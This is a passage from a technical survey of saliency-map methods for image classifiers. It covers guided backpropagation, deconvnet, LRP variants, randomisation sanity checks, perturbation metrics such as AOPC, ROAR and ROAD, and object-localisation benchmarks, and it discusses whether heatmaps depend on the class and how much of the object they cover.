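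In a random network, the positive and negative output weights cancel only approximately in the gradient, and Nie and colleagues prove that the remainder looks like random noise. Deconvnet without pooling also produces what looks like random noise, because the inactive filters cancel the active ones.

#### Local connections and max pooling

The recovery works well only if each filter covers a small patch, because the number of filters required grows with the number of weights in each. For filters with 3 × 3 × 3 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that thousands are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit covers the whole image, so a fully connected layer would need far more units.

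Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a convolutional network with random weights and 256 filters, but noise from a fully connected network with random weights and 4,096 hidden units. Even when the image was shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and the fully connected network had 70,000 hidden units, its picture was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Max pooling also lets deconvnet recover the image. An inactive unit outputs zero, so it usually loses to an active unit in the same window and receives no signal on the way back. The switches therefore approximate the mask, though imperfectly, because an active unit can also lose and an inactive one can win if the whole window is zero. Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the texture-like patterns in deconvnet heatmaps. When they added a pooling layer to the random network, the deconvnet picture changed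 from noise to a recognisable cat.

#### What training changes

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The first layer usually learns filters that respond to edges, so patches without edges activate few units and are not recovered. Later convolutional layers filter out more patches, including much of the background, which leaves an outline of the foreground object.

Nie and colleagues give a less rigorous argument for why this outline doesn't depend on the class. They found that the weights of two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer had nearly the same distribution. They infer that the backward signals from any two such units produce almost the same picture. But similar distributions don't mean that the same weights connect to the same features, so the inference needs experimental support.

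In one experiment, VGG-16 kept its trained convolutional layers, but its fully connected layers were given random weights. The guided backpropagation picture looked almost the same, although the layers that turn features into class scores no longer contained anything the network had learned. Randomising the first convolutional layer instead made the picture blurry.

They also compared heatmaps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The gradient heatmaps differed much more, pixel by pixel, than those of deconvnet or guided backpropagation. This seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that gradient heatmaps barely changed either.

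Both results could be right, because two patterns of fine noise over the same object look alike but are far apart when compared pixel by pixel. The distances were also large in a VGG-16 with random weights, which had learned no classes. A large distance therefore doesn't show that the gradient moves to a different object when we compute it for a different class.

### Randomising the network and the labels

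In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a general test for heatmaps. They replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. If a heatmap explains what the network has learned, randomizing the weights should change it.

On Inception v3, the gradient's heatmaps changed substantially, while guided backpropagation's stayed the same throughout. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that the second result was partly due to a bug in the code, which kept the guided backpropagation heatmaps identical even when the early layers were randomized. Their corrected heatmaps are insensitive only to the last layers, which fits what Nie and colleagues saw in VGG-16.

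After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the shape of the bird in the photograph was still visible in the gradient × input heatmap, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. However, the signs of the scores no longer matched the original heatmap once the top layers were random. LRP-0 equals gradient × input in rectifier networks, so an object's shape in an LRP-0 heatmap can also come from multiplying by the image.

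In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could not have learned what a handwritten 0 looks like as a class, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Gradient × input also kept the digit's shape, because it gives a score of zero to any background pixel whose value is zero.

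Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. To explain this, they analyse a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a rectifier at each position, and a score that sums the outputs. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine units covering it are active. In a uniform area, these units are all in the same state, so neighbouring pixels receive the same value. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge stands out in the heatmap.

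In this network, the outline comes from the masks, even though these discontinuous factors should make a heatmap local according to the 2015 argument. Every unit has a positive output weight, so the signals don't cancel as they do in a typical gradient.

### Why the z+ rule loses information about the class

LRP has no backward rectification, so the recovery theory doesn't apply to it directly. But Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found similar behaviour when they used the z+ rule in every layer except the first. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the heatmaps for the three most likely classes were almost identical to each other and to a heatmap for ten randomly chosen classes. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for either animal highlighted both.

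Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity of heatmaps across classes to the masks and pooling switches, which are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation and attribute the similarity to the rule's lack of negative numbers.

For a fixed image, the z+ rule multiplies the relevance in each layer by a matrix of shares, none of them negative. Suppose there are two units in every layer, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts at the "cat" unit or at the "dog" unit, it spreads as follows:

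| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) |

Each layer mixes the two signals a little more, and after five layers they are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, the product of a long sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which has the form C = cγᵀ. Multiplying any signal v by such a matrix gives

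Cv = (γᵀv) · c

The bracket is a single number, so the starting signal can change only the strength and sign of the heatmap, whose pattern is always c. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes the change in strength.

The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit whose columns overlap. Fully connected layers satisfy the overlap condition. Convolutional layers mix signals more slowly, because units at distant positions have no inputs in common. In these layers, the pattern within each small region becomes fixed first, while the upper layers can still make one region brighter than another.

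#### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 images for each. In one experiment, they replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two different random signals, propagated each down through the network, and measured the cosine similarity of the results. A value of 1 means the two signals have the same direction and so produce the same pattern.

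For almost every modified rule, the similarity reached at least 0.99. With the z+ rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The αβ-rule also converged with the settings from the 2015 comparison, α = 2 and β = −1. Raising α to 5 weakened the convergence on VGG-16, but convergence remained considerable on ResNet-50. Still larger values of α avoided convergence but made the heatmaps noisy.

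They also compared the heatmap for the correct class with the one for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The SSIM was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

Two of the rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, did not converge. LRP-0 avoided convergence because its matrices, like the gradient's, contain negative entries that can keep different signals apart. Negative entries aren't always enough, however, since the αβ-rule with α = 2 also has them and still converged. DeepLIFT, which explains how the score differs from the score for a reference image, lets positive and negative signals influence each other at each layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the interaction had prevented it.

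The z+ rule's non-negative shares make it continuous and keep its values bounded, but they also make its heatmaps nearly independent of the class. For this rule, at least, a heatmap of the whole object may be steady partly because it contains little information about the decision.

### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues tried to restore the missing information by subtraction. Contrastive LRP computes one heatmap R for the target class and a second heatmap, R_dual, for its opposite:

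R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

They define the opposite of "zebra" either by distributing the zebra score evenly among all the other classes or by reversing the sign of every weight leading to the zebra unit. The heatmaps for "zebra" and its opposite start with the same total relevance, so whatever they have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

In the cat and dog example, two layers of mixing leave (0.52, 0.48) for "cat" and (0.48, 0.52) for "dog". Subtracting the "dog" values from the "cat" values and removing the negative result gives (0.04, 0), which marks only the cat. After five layers, the result is (0.00032, 0). The heatmap looks the same once we rescale the colours, but it now depends on a difference of less than a thousandth of the relevance. Sixt and colleagues therefore argue that subtraction does not remove the underlying convergence.

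On photographs with several animals, the contrastive heatmaps highlighted the right animal. In a numerical test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Gu and colleagues located the highest-scoring pixel in each heatmap, replaced a 9 by 9 patch around it with average pixel values, and recorded how much the activation of the correct class's unit fell.

| How the patch was chosen | Average fall, AlexNet | Average fall, VGG-16 |
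|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP, mostly z+ rule | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Contrastive LRP improved on LRP in both networks, but only slightly in VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best. Guided backpropagation is almost unaffected by the choice of class, so this result suggests that the test is a weak measure of class-specificity. Because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, a method that finds the most prominent detail will often find something that matters for the correct label.

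Subtraction can also remove whole-object evidence. If an animal's legs support "zebra" and the other classes equally, their contributions cancel out, even though they added to the zebra score. The remaining heatmap shows what distinguishes a zebra from the other classes, which may be only its stripes. Gu and colleagues report that similar classes still receive similar heatmaps, and that the heatmaps aren't always meaningful.

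*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a worse failure in a small example network. The penalties from two other classes cancel all the relevance of a hidden unit that should have received some, so the final heatmap assigns the relevance to the wrong input.

### What randomisation tests can and cannot settle

Several of LRP's developers replied to these tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which begins with two conflicting results. On 1,000 ImageNet images, heatmaps from guided backpropagation and several LRP variants changed less than gradient heatmaps when the upper layers were randomized. But the same methods were clearly better than the gradient at finding regions whose blurring lowers the classifier's output.

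Their first explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM includes a factor that depends on the covariance σ_AB between two heatmaps A and B:

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the heatmaps within a small patch, and C₂ is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero when the variances are much larger than C₂. A method that returned new random noise each time, without using the network, would therefore appear highly sensitive to the network's weights. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so their good results may not come from sensitivity to the learned weights alone.

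The other explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake relevant. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 and found that LRP still marked features such as the outline of a fish as relevant, and the lake and the grass as irrelevant.

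Regions with strong activations are also likely to stay important when weights are randomised. Suppose a unit receives input from two equally large groups of units, and the activations in one are at least ten times those in the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, a theorem shows that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights. Skip connections in residual networks preserve even more of the original signal. Randomising one layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap shouldn't change much either.

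Binder and colleagues accept that random weights should have some effect on a heatmap, but they object to ranking methods by the size of that effect. Their objection is reasonable, and it weakens the argument that the gradient is preferable because its heatmaps change the most.

That objection doesn't explain the results for different classes, though, because Sixt and colleagues left the network's weights unchanged when they computed heatmaps for a random class. Some similarity between heatmaps is still natural, since a blank background is irrelevant to every class. But if a picture contains a cat and a dog, nearly identical heatmaps for the two labels can't show which animal supported which label.

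#### Different rules at different depths

Composite LRP is a more practical approach that applies different rules to different layers. It uses LRP-0 or the ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output, and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers below. The upper layers retain negative relevance, which helps distinguish the classes, while the rule in the lower layers reduces the noise that gradient × input would produce.

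Binder and colleagues vary the rules more finely across the layers of VGG-16. They apply LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the γ-rule in the convolutional layers, where γ decays exponentially from 1.0 to 0.01 across the layers. In the pooling layers, they divide relevance in proportion to the squared activations. For the first layer, they use a special rule that accounts for the range of possible pixel values.

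Sixt and colleagues tested composites that combine LRP-0 with the αβ-rule, using α = 1 or α = 2. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 changed the heatmaps, but it mainly changed the brightness of whole regions, while the detail within each region stayed the same. The signals remained distinct in the fully connected layers and began to converge as soon as they reached the layers that use the αβ-rule.

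On ResNet-50, the composites didn't solve the problem. This network has only one fully connected layer, and the average pooling below it sends the same signal to every position. The next convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few 3 by 3 filters can mix signals from most of the image.

The convergence theorem doesn't cover composites that use the γ-rule, because that rule keeps some negative contributions when γ is small. Whether these composites preserve more detail about the class has to be tested experimentally.

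#### More recent interpretations

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy still lists failing sanity checks as the characteristic problem of methods with modified backward rules, and gives guided backpropagation as the example. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that such methods can produce almost the same heatmap after the weights have changed. It adds that the methods have helped researchers detect spurious correlations, and it criticises earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new.

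The paper proposes that these heatmaps represent the input information used in the decision, not a score for each input. That would explain why a heatmap can be useful without being class-specific. If a watermark shows up in it, the network has probably passed information about the watermark to its upper layers, but the heatmap would not show whether this raised or lowered the score for "horse".

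### When an outline is evidence for the class

The best way to check whether a heatmap depends on the class is to use a picture with two objects. If the heatmap for "zebra" covers the zebra and the heatmap for "elephant" covers the elephant, the choice of object depends on the class. If the picture contains only a zebra, a heatmap that covers it looks equally convincing whether it depends on the class or would highlight any foreground object. Sixt and colleagues note that the images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet usually contain a single class of object, which may be why this problem went unnoticed for so long.

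The outlines from deconvnet and guided backpropagation fail this check, as do those from the z+ rule when it is applied through nearly the whole network. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = −1 probably also fails in deep networks, because it converges in the same way. The fuller heatmaps that Samek and colleagues saw in 2015 are therefore weak evidence that the classifier used the whole object, even if LRP identified important regions better than the gradient did.

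A heatmap that highlights the right object for a class doesn't show that every highlighted part contributed to the class score. On VGG-16, a composite heatmap can brighten the zebra when we ask about "zebra", while its lower layers add the same legs, head and stripes for any class. To find out whether the legs contributed to the score, we have to alter them and run the classifier again.

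## What happens when the highlighted regions are destroyed

Samek and colleagues used a test called region perturbation in their 2015 comparison. The test destroys small regions of a picture in the order a heatmap ranks them and records the class score after each step. If the heatmap ranks the regions that the classifier relied on highest, the score should fall quickly.

They summarise the fall with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

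AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))⟩, with k running from 0 to L

Here f is the class score, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k regions are destroyed, and L is the number of steps. The angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the data set.

Suppose a score starts at 10, and three regions contribute 6, 1 and 1 to it. Two heatmaps rank these regions in different orders:

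| Step | Score if the largest contribution goes first | Fall so far | Score if it goes last | Fall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The first order has an AOPC of 21/4 = 5.25, and the second has 11/4 = 2.75. Both destroy the same regions in the end, so the difference comes entirely from the order.

### The 2015 results

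Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three data sets: ILSVRC2012, which is part of ImageNet, and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. At each step they replaced a patch of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if arbitrary changes to it lower the score. They stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, and ran the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

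LRP had the highest AOPC on all three data sets, followed by deconvnet. Gradient saliency did worst. It fell below a random ordering of the patches on SUN397, but beat the random ordering on MIT Places, at least in the early steps.

The same classifier, trained on MIT Places, was used for both scene collections. Samek and colleagues therefore suggest that the SUN397 images lie outside the range of its training images. If so, the derivatives describe small variations of the score in a region where training has not shaped it properly. They expect this to affect LRP and deconvnet less because they regard both as global explanations. This explanation of one surprising result is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

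They also compared how well the heatmaps compress, since a noisy image needs a larger file. For ILSVRC2012, the average PNG file was 177 KB for gradient saliency, 164 KB for deconvnet and 154 KB for LRP, and the JPEG files were 22, 18 and 13 KB. The order was the same on the other two data sets, and LRP also did best on a measure of entropy.

Samek and colleagues count the small file sizes of LRP heatmaps in the method's favour because they want heatmaps to be sparse. But small files are only evidence that the heatmaps contain less noise, not that they cover more of the object.

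### Why a few details can score well

AOPC doesn't measure coverage either. Suppose a dog covers ten patches of an image. Destroying the patch with its eye lowers the score by 6, and destroying any of the other nine lowers it by 0.4. After three steps, three possible heatmaps compare as follows:

| Heatmap | Fall after one, two and three steps | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Marks only the eye, then the background | 6, 6, 6 | 4.5 |
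| Marks the whole dog, with the eye first | 6, 6.4, 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Marks the whole dog evenly, average over random orders | 0.96, 1.92, 2.88 | 1.44 |

The heatmap that leaves out nine tenths of the dog does almost as well as the complete, correctly ordered one, and about three times as well as the one that colours the dog evenly. A high AOPC therefore shows that a method finds damaging regions early, but it is a poor measure of how much of the evidence the method finds. Stopping at 15.7% of the image makes this worse, because if an object fills half the picture, even a perfect ranking will have covered less than a third of the object.

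Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first is more sensitive to evidence the heatmap leaves out. If a heatmap marks only the eye, the rest of the dog disappears along with the background, and the score falls by up to 3.6 while the eye is still visible. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies this order to vision transformers, removing up to 90% of the pixels, and also tests whether the top 10% or 20% are enough for the prediction. A heatmap that marks only a few details can still do well on these tests if the classifier needs nothing else.

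### What else differed between the methods

Samek and colleagues argue that their test does not artificially favour LRP, because it does not use LRP's rule that the score is conserved. But the methods also differ in ways that are unrelated to conservation or continuity, and these differences affect the ranking.

One difference between LRP and gradient saliency is how they treat sign. LRP gives negative scores to evidence against the class, so regions containing it are destroyed last. Gradient saliency keeps only the size of the derivative, so it can rank such evidence near the top. Destroying that evidence raises the class score and lowers the AOPC.

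The methods also treat colour differently. For gradient saliency and deconvnet, Samek and colleagues combined the heatmap values of a pixel's three colour channels with a norm, which ignores their signs. For LRP they added the values. A pixel with channel values of 3, −3 and 0 gets 3 or about 4.2 under the two norms they used, but 0 under LRP's sum. Unlike the other two methods, LRP also takes the pixel's own value into account.

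Any of these differences could explain part of LRP's lead. Deconvnet and gradient saliency make a cleaner comparison because they differ only at the rectifier. But deconvnet also rectifies the backward signal there, so its better result cannot be attributed to continuity either.

#### What the ε-rule's result means

The ε-rule did slightly better than the αβ-rule, and this is the result that fits the continuity argument least well. At ε = 0.01, the ε-rule should be close to gradient × input, so a method that nearly keeps the mask would have matched or beaten one that departs much further from it.

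This would also weaken the explanation for SUN397. Gradient × input uses the same derivatives as gradient saliency, so if those derivatives were unreliable on unfamiliar images, the ε-rule with a small ε should have done poorly too. Its success would suggest that the difference came from the signs, the colour sums or the multiplication by the input.

However, Samek and colleagues also tested ε = 100, and they describe the ε-rule's advantage without separating this setting from ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.01, the factors that replace the mask are 0.990 for a unit with z = 1 and 0.999 for a unit with z = 10, so both units pass on nearly the full signal. At ε = 100, the factors are 0.0099 and 0.091, so the stronger unit has a factor about nine times as large. A good result at ε = 100 would be compatible with the idea that soft gates help.

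The gap between the two rules was small. Samek and colleagues took the settings from earlier work without tuning them, and expected the rules to perform similarly with tuned settings.

### Retraining after the pixels are gone

An image full of random patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the class score might fall either because the classifier has lost its evidence or because it cannot handle such an image.

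Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. So the damaged images still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it.

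Their alternative, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better heatmap method.

Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones remained to be removed.

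"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" removed the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest, then trained five networks for each setting on the altered images from ImageNet, a bird data set and a food data set. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, and no better than an edge filter that ignores the classifier. All three methods had seemed to work when the networks were not retrained.

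The gradient here keeps its sign, so it differs slightly from gradient saliency. Squaring the derivatives, which ranks them by size, made the result slightly better than random. The tests did not include LRP, so they cannot show whether it would keep its 2015 lead after retraining.

#### Averaging the gradient or its square

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, did no better than a single gradient. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives across the copies.

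The difference matters when a derivative changes sign between copies. If it is 1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives the pixel 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 1. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the two successful methods give nearly the same value whenever the average is close to zero.

In the examples that Hooker and colleagues inspected, these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. With enough noisy copies, the results of both SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared change gradually with the image, but only the squared version seemed to pick out whole objects. Gradual change was therefore not enough to make a method pick out whole objects, which bears directly on the 2015 argument.

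ROAR also treats coverage differently from AOPC. Hooker and colleagues point out that accuracy may not fall until all the features carrying the same information are removed. If either the wheels or the headlamps are enough to recognise a car, a new network trained on pictures without headlamps can learn to use the wheels. A heatmap that marks only the headlamps would then score badly on ROAR, even if the original network used only the headlamps.

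ROAR therefore tests the data as much as the classifier. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise distinguishes AOPC, which measures a particular model, from ROAR, which indicates whether a method identifies the key features of the data set.

### Clues left by the missing pixels

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from which pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. When a good heatmap is used to remove the object, the position of the gap still shows which side it was on, so accuracy stays high and ROAR wrongly gives the heatmap a poor score.

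An experiment on CIFAR-10 trained a network on only the gaps left in the images, with no colours or other image content. For one heatmap method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Rong and colleagues hide the gaps by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adding a little noise. Direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all their values together.

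Rong and colleagues compared eight methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of the methods from removing the most relevant pixels first was uncorrelated with the ranking from removing the least relevant first (−0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). With the new filling, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58. Retraining then made little difference to the ranking, so they dropped it and named the test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

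Changing the fill had a large effect on the methods that average over noise. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients moved from last place to first among the four versions. The squared and variance versions came third and fourth, although they had done well in the ROAR experiments. The data sets and networks differ, but a result that changes this much with the fill colour is weak evidence about whether heatmaps show whole objects.

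ROAR may also favour spatially smooth heatmaps. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so if the removed pixels are scattered, a retrained network can often infer them from those that remain. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) blurred the heatmaps of its own method before running ROAR on CIFAR-10. Blurring alone brought the method's result up to the level of Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are much coarser. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

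If a classifier isn't retrained on the altered images, its prediction may change because of the alteration itself rather than the loss of important evidence. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows that deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels can change the prediction of both a ResNet and a vision transformer while most of the content is still visible. It also reports that the usual perturbation tests often don't clearly distinguish established heatmap methods from randomly generated heatmaps.

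### A comparison from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the gradient with several LRP rules on 565 ImageNet photographs. One test removes up to about 20% of the pixels, highest-ranked first, and replaces them with the image's average. Another removes patches of 39 by 39 pixels. Both tests measure the area under the curve of the class score, so lower values are better.

The tests use the absolute values of the heatmaps, so LRP loses the advantage of ranking negative evidence last. For methods with adjustable settings, the table shows the version that did best in perturbation tests on 50 separate images. The αβ-rule's settings are fixed at α = 2 and β = −1.

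| Method | VGG-16, pixels | VGG-16, patches | Vision transformer, pixels | Vision transformer, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 10.96 | 6.47 | 8.08 | 6.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.24 | 5.77 | 7.02 | 5.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.89 | 6.44 | 7.93 | 5.71 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 8.17 | 5.49 | 6.76 | 4.89 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 7.89 | 5.08 | 6.40 | 4.60 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 9.49 | 5.18 | 6.97 | 4.85 |

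All three LRP rules beat gradient saliency in every column, so the 2015 ranking holds on newer networks and does not depend on the signs. Multiplying by the input probably does not fully explain LRP's advantage either, because integrated gradients also multiplies by the input and did worse than gradient saliency when pixels were removed from VGG-16's images.

The ranking of the LRP rules depends on the size of the destroyed regions. On VGG-16, the ε-rule outperformed the αβ-rule when single pixels were destroyed, but did worse when whole patches were. The small advantage of the ε-rule in 2015 could therefore be partly due to the 9 by 9 patches.

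Varying ε in the ε-rule is a better test of soft gates, because only the width of the gate changes. On VGG-16, raising ε from 0.5 to 1 improved the result from 8.61 to 8.17 for pixels and from 5.69 to 5.49 for patches. On ResNet-50, ε = 2, the largest value tried, performed best in the perturbation tests on the 50 images. Moving away from gradient × input seems to help in these convolutional networks, although a larger ε also gives more weight to strongly active units.

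The SmoothGrad results suggest a different cause. SmoothGrad improved on gradient saliency in both networks in the table and in ResNet-50, where the result for pixels fell from 5.91 to 5.19. The vision transformer already uses smooth gates, and SmoothGrad helped there about as much as elsewhere, so its benefit, at least in the transformer, cannot come from softening a hard mask.

*Playing the Network Backward* also introduces a modified αβ-rule that concentrates the signal on the strongest paths. On the vision transformer, this rule placed 71% of the heatmap's total inside the object's outline, compared with 64% for the best existing methods. In the pixel test, where lower is better, it scored 7.48, much worse than the 6.43 scored by AttnLRP, one of those methods. So a heatmap can place more of its total on the object and still be worse at finding the pixels whose removal lowers the classifier's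 score.

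## How much of the object the heatmaps cover

The 71% and 64% from *Playing the Network Backward* are the shares of a heatmap's total mass that fall inside the object's outline. They don't measure coverage, which is how much of the object the heatmap highlights. The 2015 argument makes a prediction about coverage, but many benchmarks measure mass.

Suppose an object fills 100 pixels of a 400-pixel picture. One heatmap highlights five of the object's pixels equally and nothing else, so its mass is 100% and its coverage is 5%. Another highlights the whole object and 25 background pixels equally. Its mass is only 80%, but its coverage is 100%. Benchmarks use several measures, which rank these two heatmaps differently:

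| Measure | What it compares | Five pixels | Whole object and 25 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Heatmap total on the object, as a share of the whole total | 100% | 80% |
| Outside-inside ratio (lower is better) | Average score outside the object, divided by the average inside | 0 | 0.08 |
| Rank accuracy | Share of the 100 highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object | About 28% | 80% |
| Pixel average precision | Precision, averaged over all levels of recall | About 29% | 80% |
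| Coverage | Highlighted share of the object | 5% | 100% |

Rank accuracy always selects as many pixels as the object has. The five-pixel heatmap supplies only five, so its score in the table is based on choosing the other 95 at random from the unmarked pixels. Pixel average precision lowers a threshold step by step. At each step, precision is the share of selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object selected. For the five-pixel heatmap, precision is 100% up to a recall of 5%. The next step selects the entire picture, so precision drops to 25%, and the average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.29.

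Both measures reflect how much of the object a heatmap covers but ignore how bright each pixel is. A heatmap that puts 99% of its total brightness on five pixels and spreads the rest over the object's other 95 pixels scores 100% on both, although a viewer would see only five dots.

Many tests instead draw a rectangle around the highlighted pixels and compare it with a hand-drawn box. The rectangle usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with the hand-drawn box is at least 50%. This measures how far the highlighted pixels spread more than how much of the object they cover, since a few dots on a dog's nose, tail and paws can produce a perfect box.

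The pass mark is also lenient. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) includes results for class activation mapping (CAM), which computes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. On CUB, a data set of bird photographs, CAM's boxes passed for 70.4% of the images, although the average overlap was only 56.7%.

### Finding objects with gradient saliency

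In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues entered gradient saliency in ImageNet's object localisation challenge. To reach beyond the most discriminative part of an object, they used a colour segmentation program called GraphCut:

1. They used the highest-scoring 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours.
2. They used the lowest-scoring 30% as samples of the background.
3. GraphCut assigned the picture's pixels to the object or the background.
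4. They kept the largest connected region of the object and drew a box around it.

They did this for each of the five most likely classes and had an error of 46.4% on the test images. The winning entry, which was trained on marked object locations, had an error of 29.9%. If an object fills half the picture, the highest-scoring 5% of pixels cover at most a tenth of it, so GraphCut must have added most of the coverage. The result shows that gradient saliency can indicate where an object is, but it doesn't show how much of the object the saliency highlights.

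*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) compared several methods on ImageNet without the colour segmentation. It gave each method the correct label, applied a simple threshold to the heatmap and drew a box. The errors for GoogleNet were:

| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Excitation backpropagation | 38.7% |
| Gradient saliency | 41.6% |
| Deconvnet | 41.6% |
| CAM | 48.1% |
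| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 57.0% |
| LRP | 57.8% |

The tie between gradient saliency and deconvnet does not support the idea that deconvnet's heatmaps cover more of the object. The LRP result looks even worse for the 2015 argument, but the test is weak evidence about LRP as a whole, because two versions of LRP had the best and worst results. Excitation backpropagation, which did best, is equivalent to LRP with the z+ rule in every layer, as Arras and colleagues point out.

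The contrastive version subtracts the heatmap of an opposing signal, much as contrastive LRP does. According to the paper, it usually highlights only the most discriminative part of an object, although heatmaps that cover the whole object do better on the task. This supports the earlier concern that subtraction can remove evidence for the whole object.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) reports two simple baselines for these errors, 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre of every image and 59.7% for a box around the entire image. Gradient saliency had an error of 41.7%, almost the same as in the 2016 test and only 4.6 percentage points lower than the centre box.

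LRP's 57.8% error is close to that of a box around the entire image. But a few bright dots in the background can greatly enlarge a box, so a large error does not necessarily mean that a heatmap misses much of the object.

### Relevance inside a bounding box

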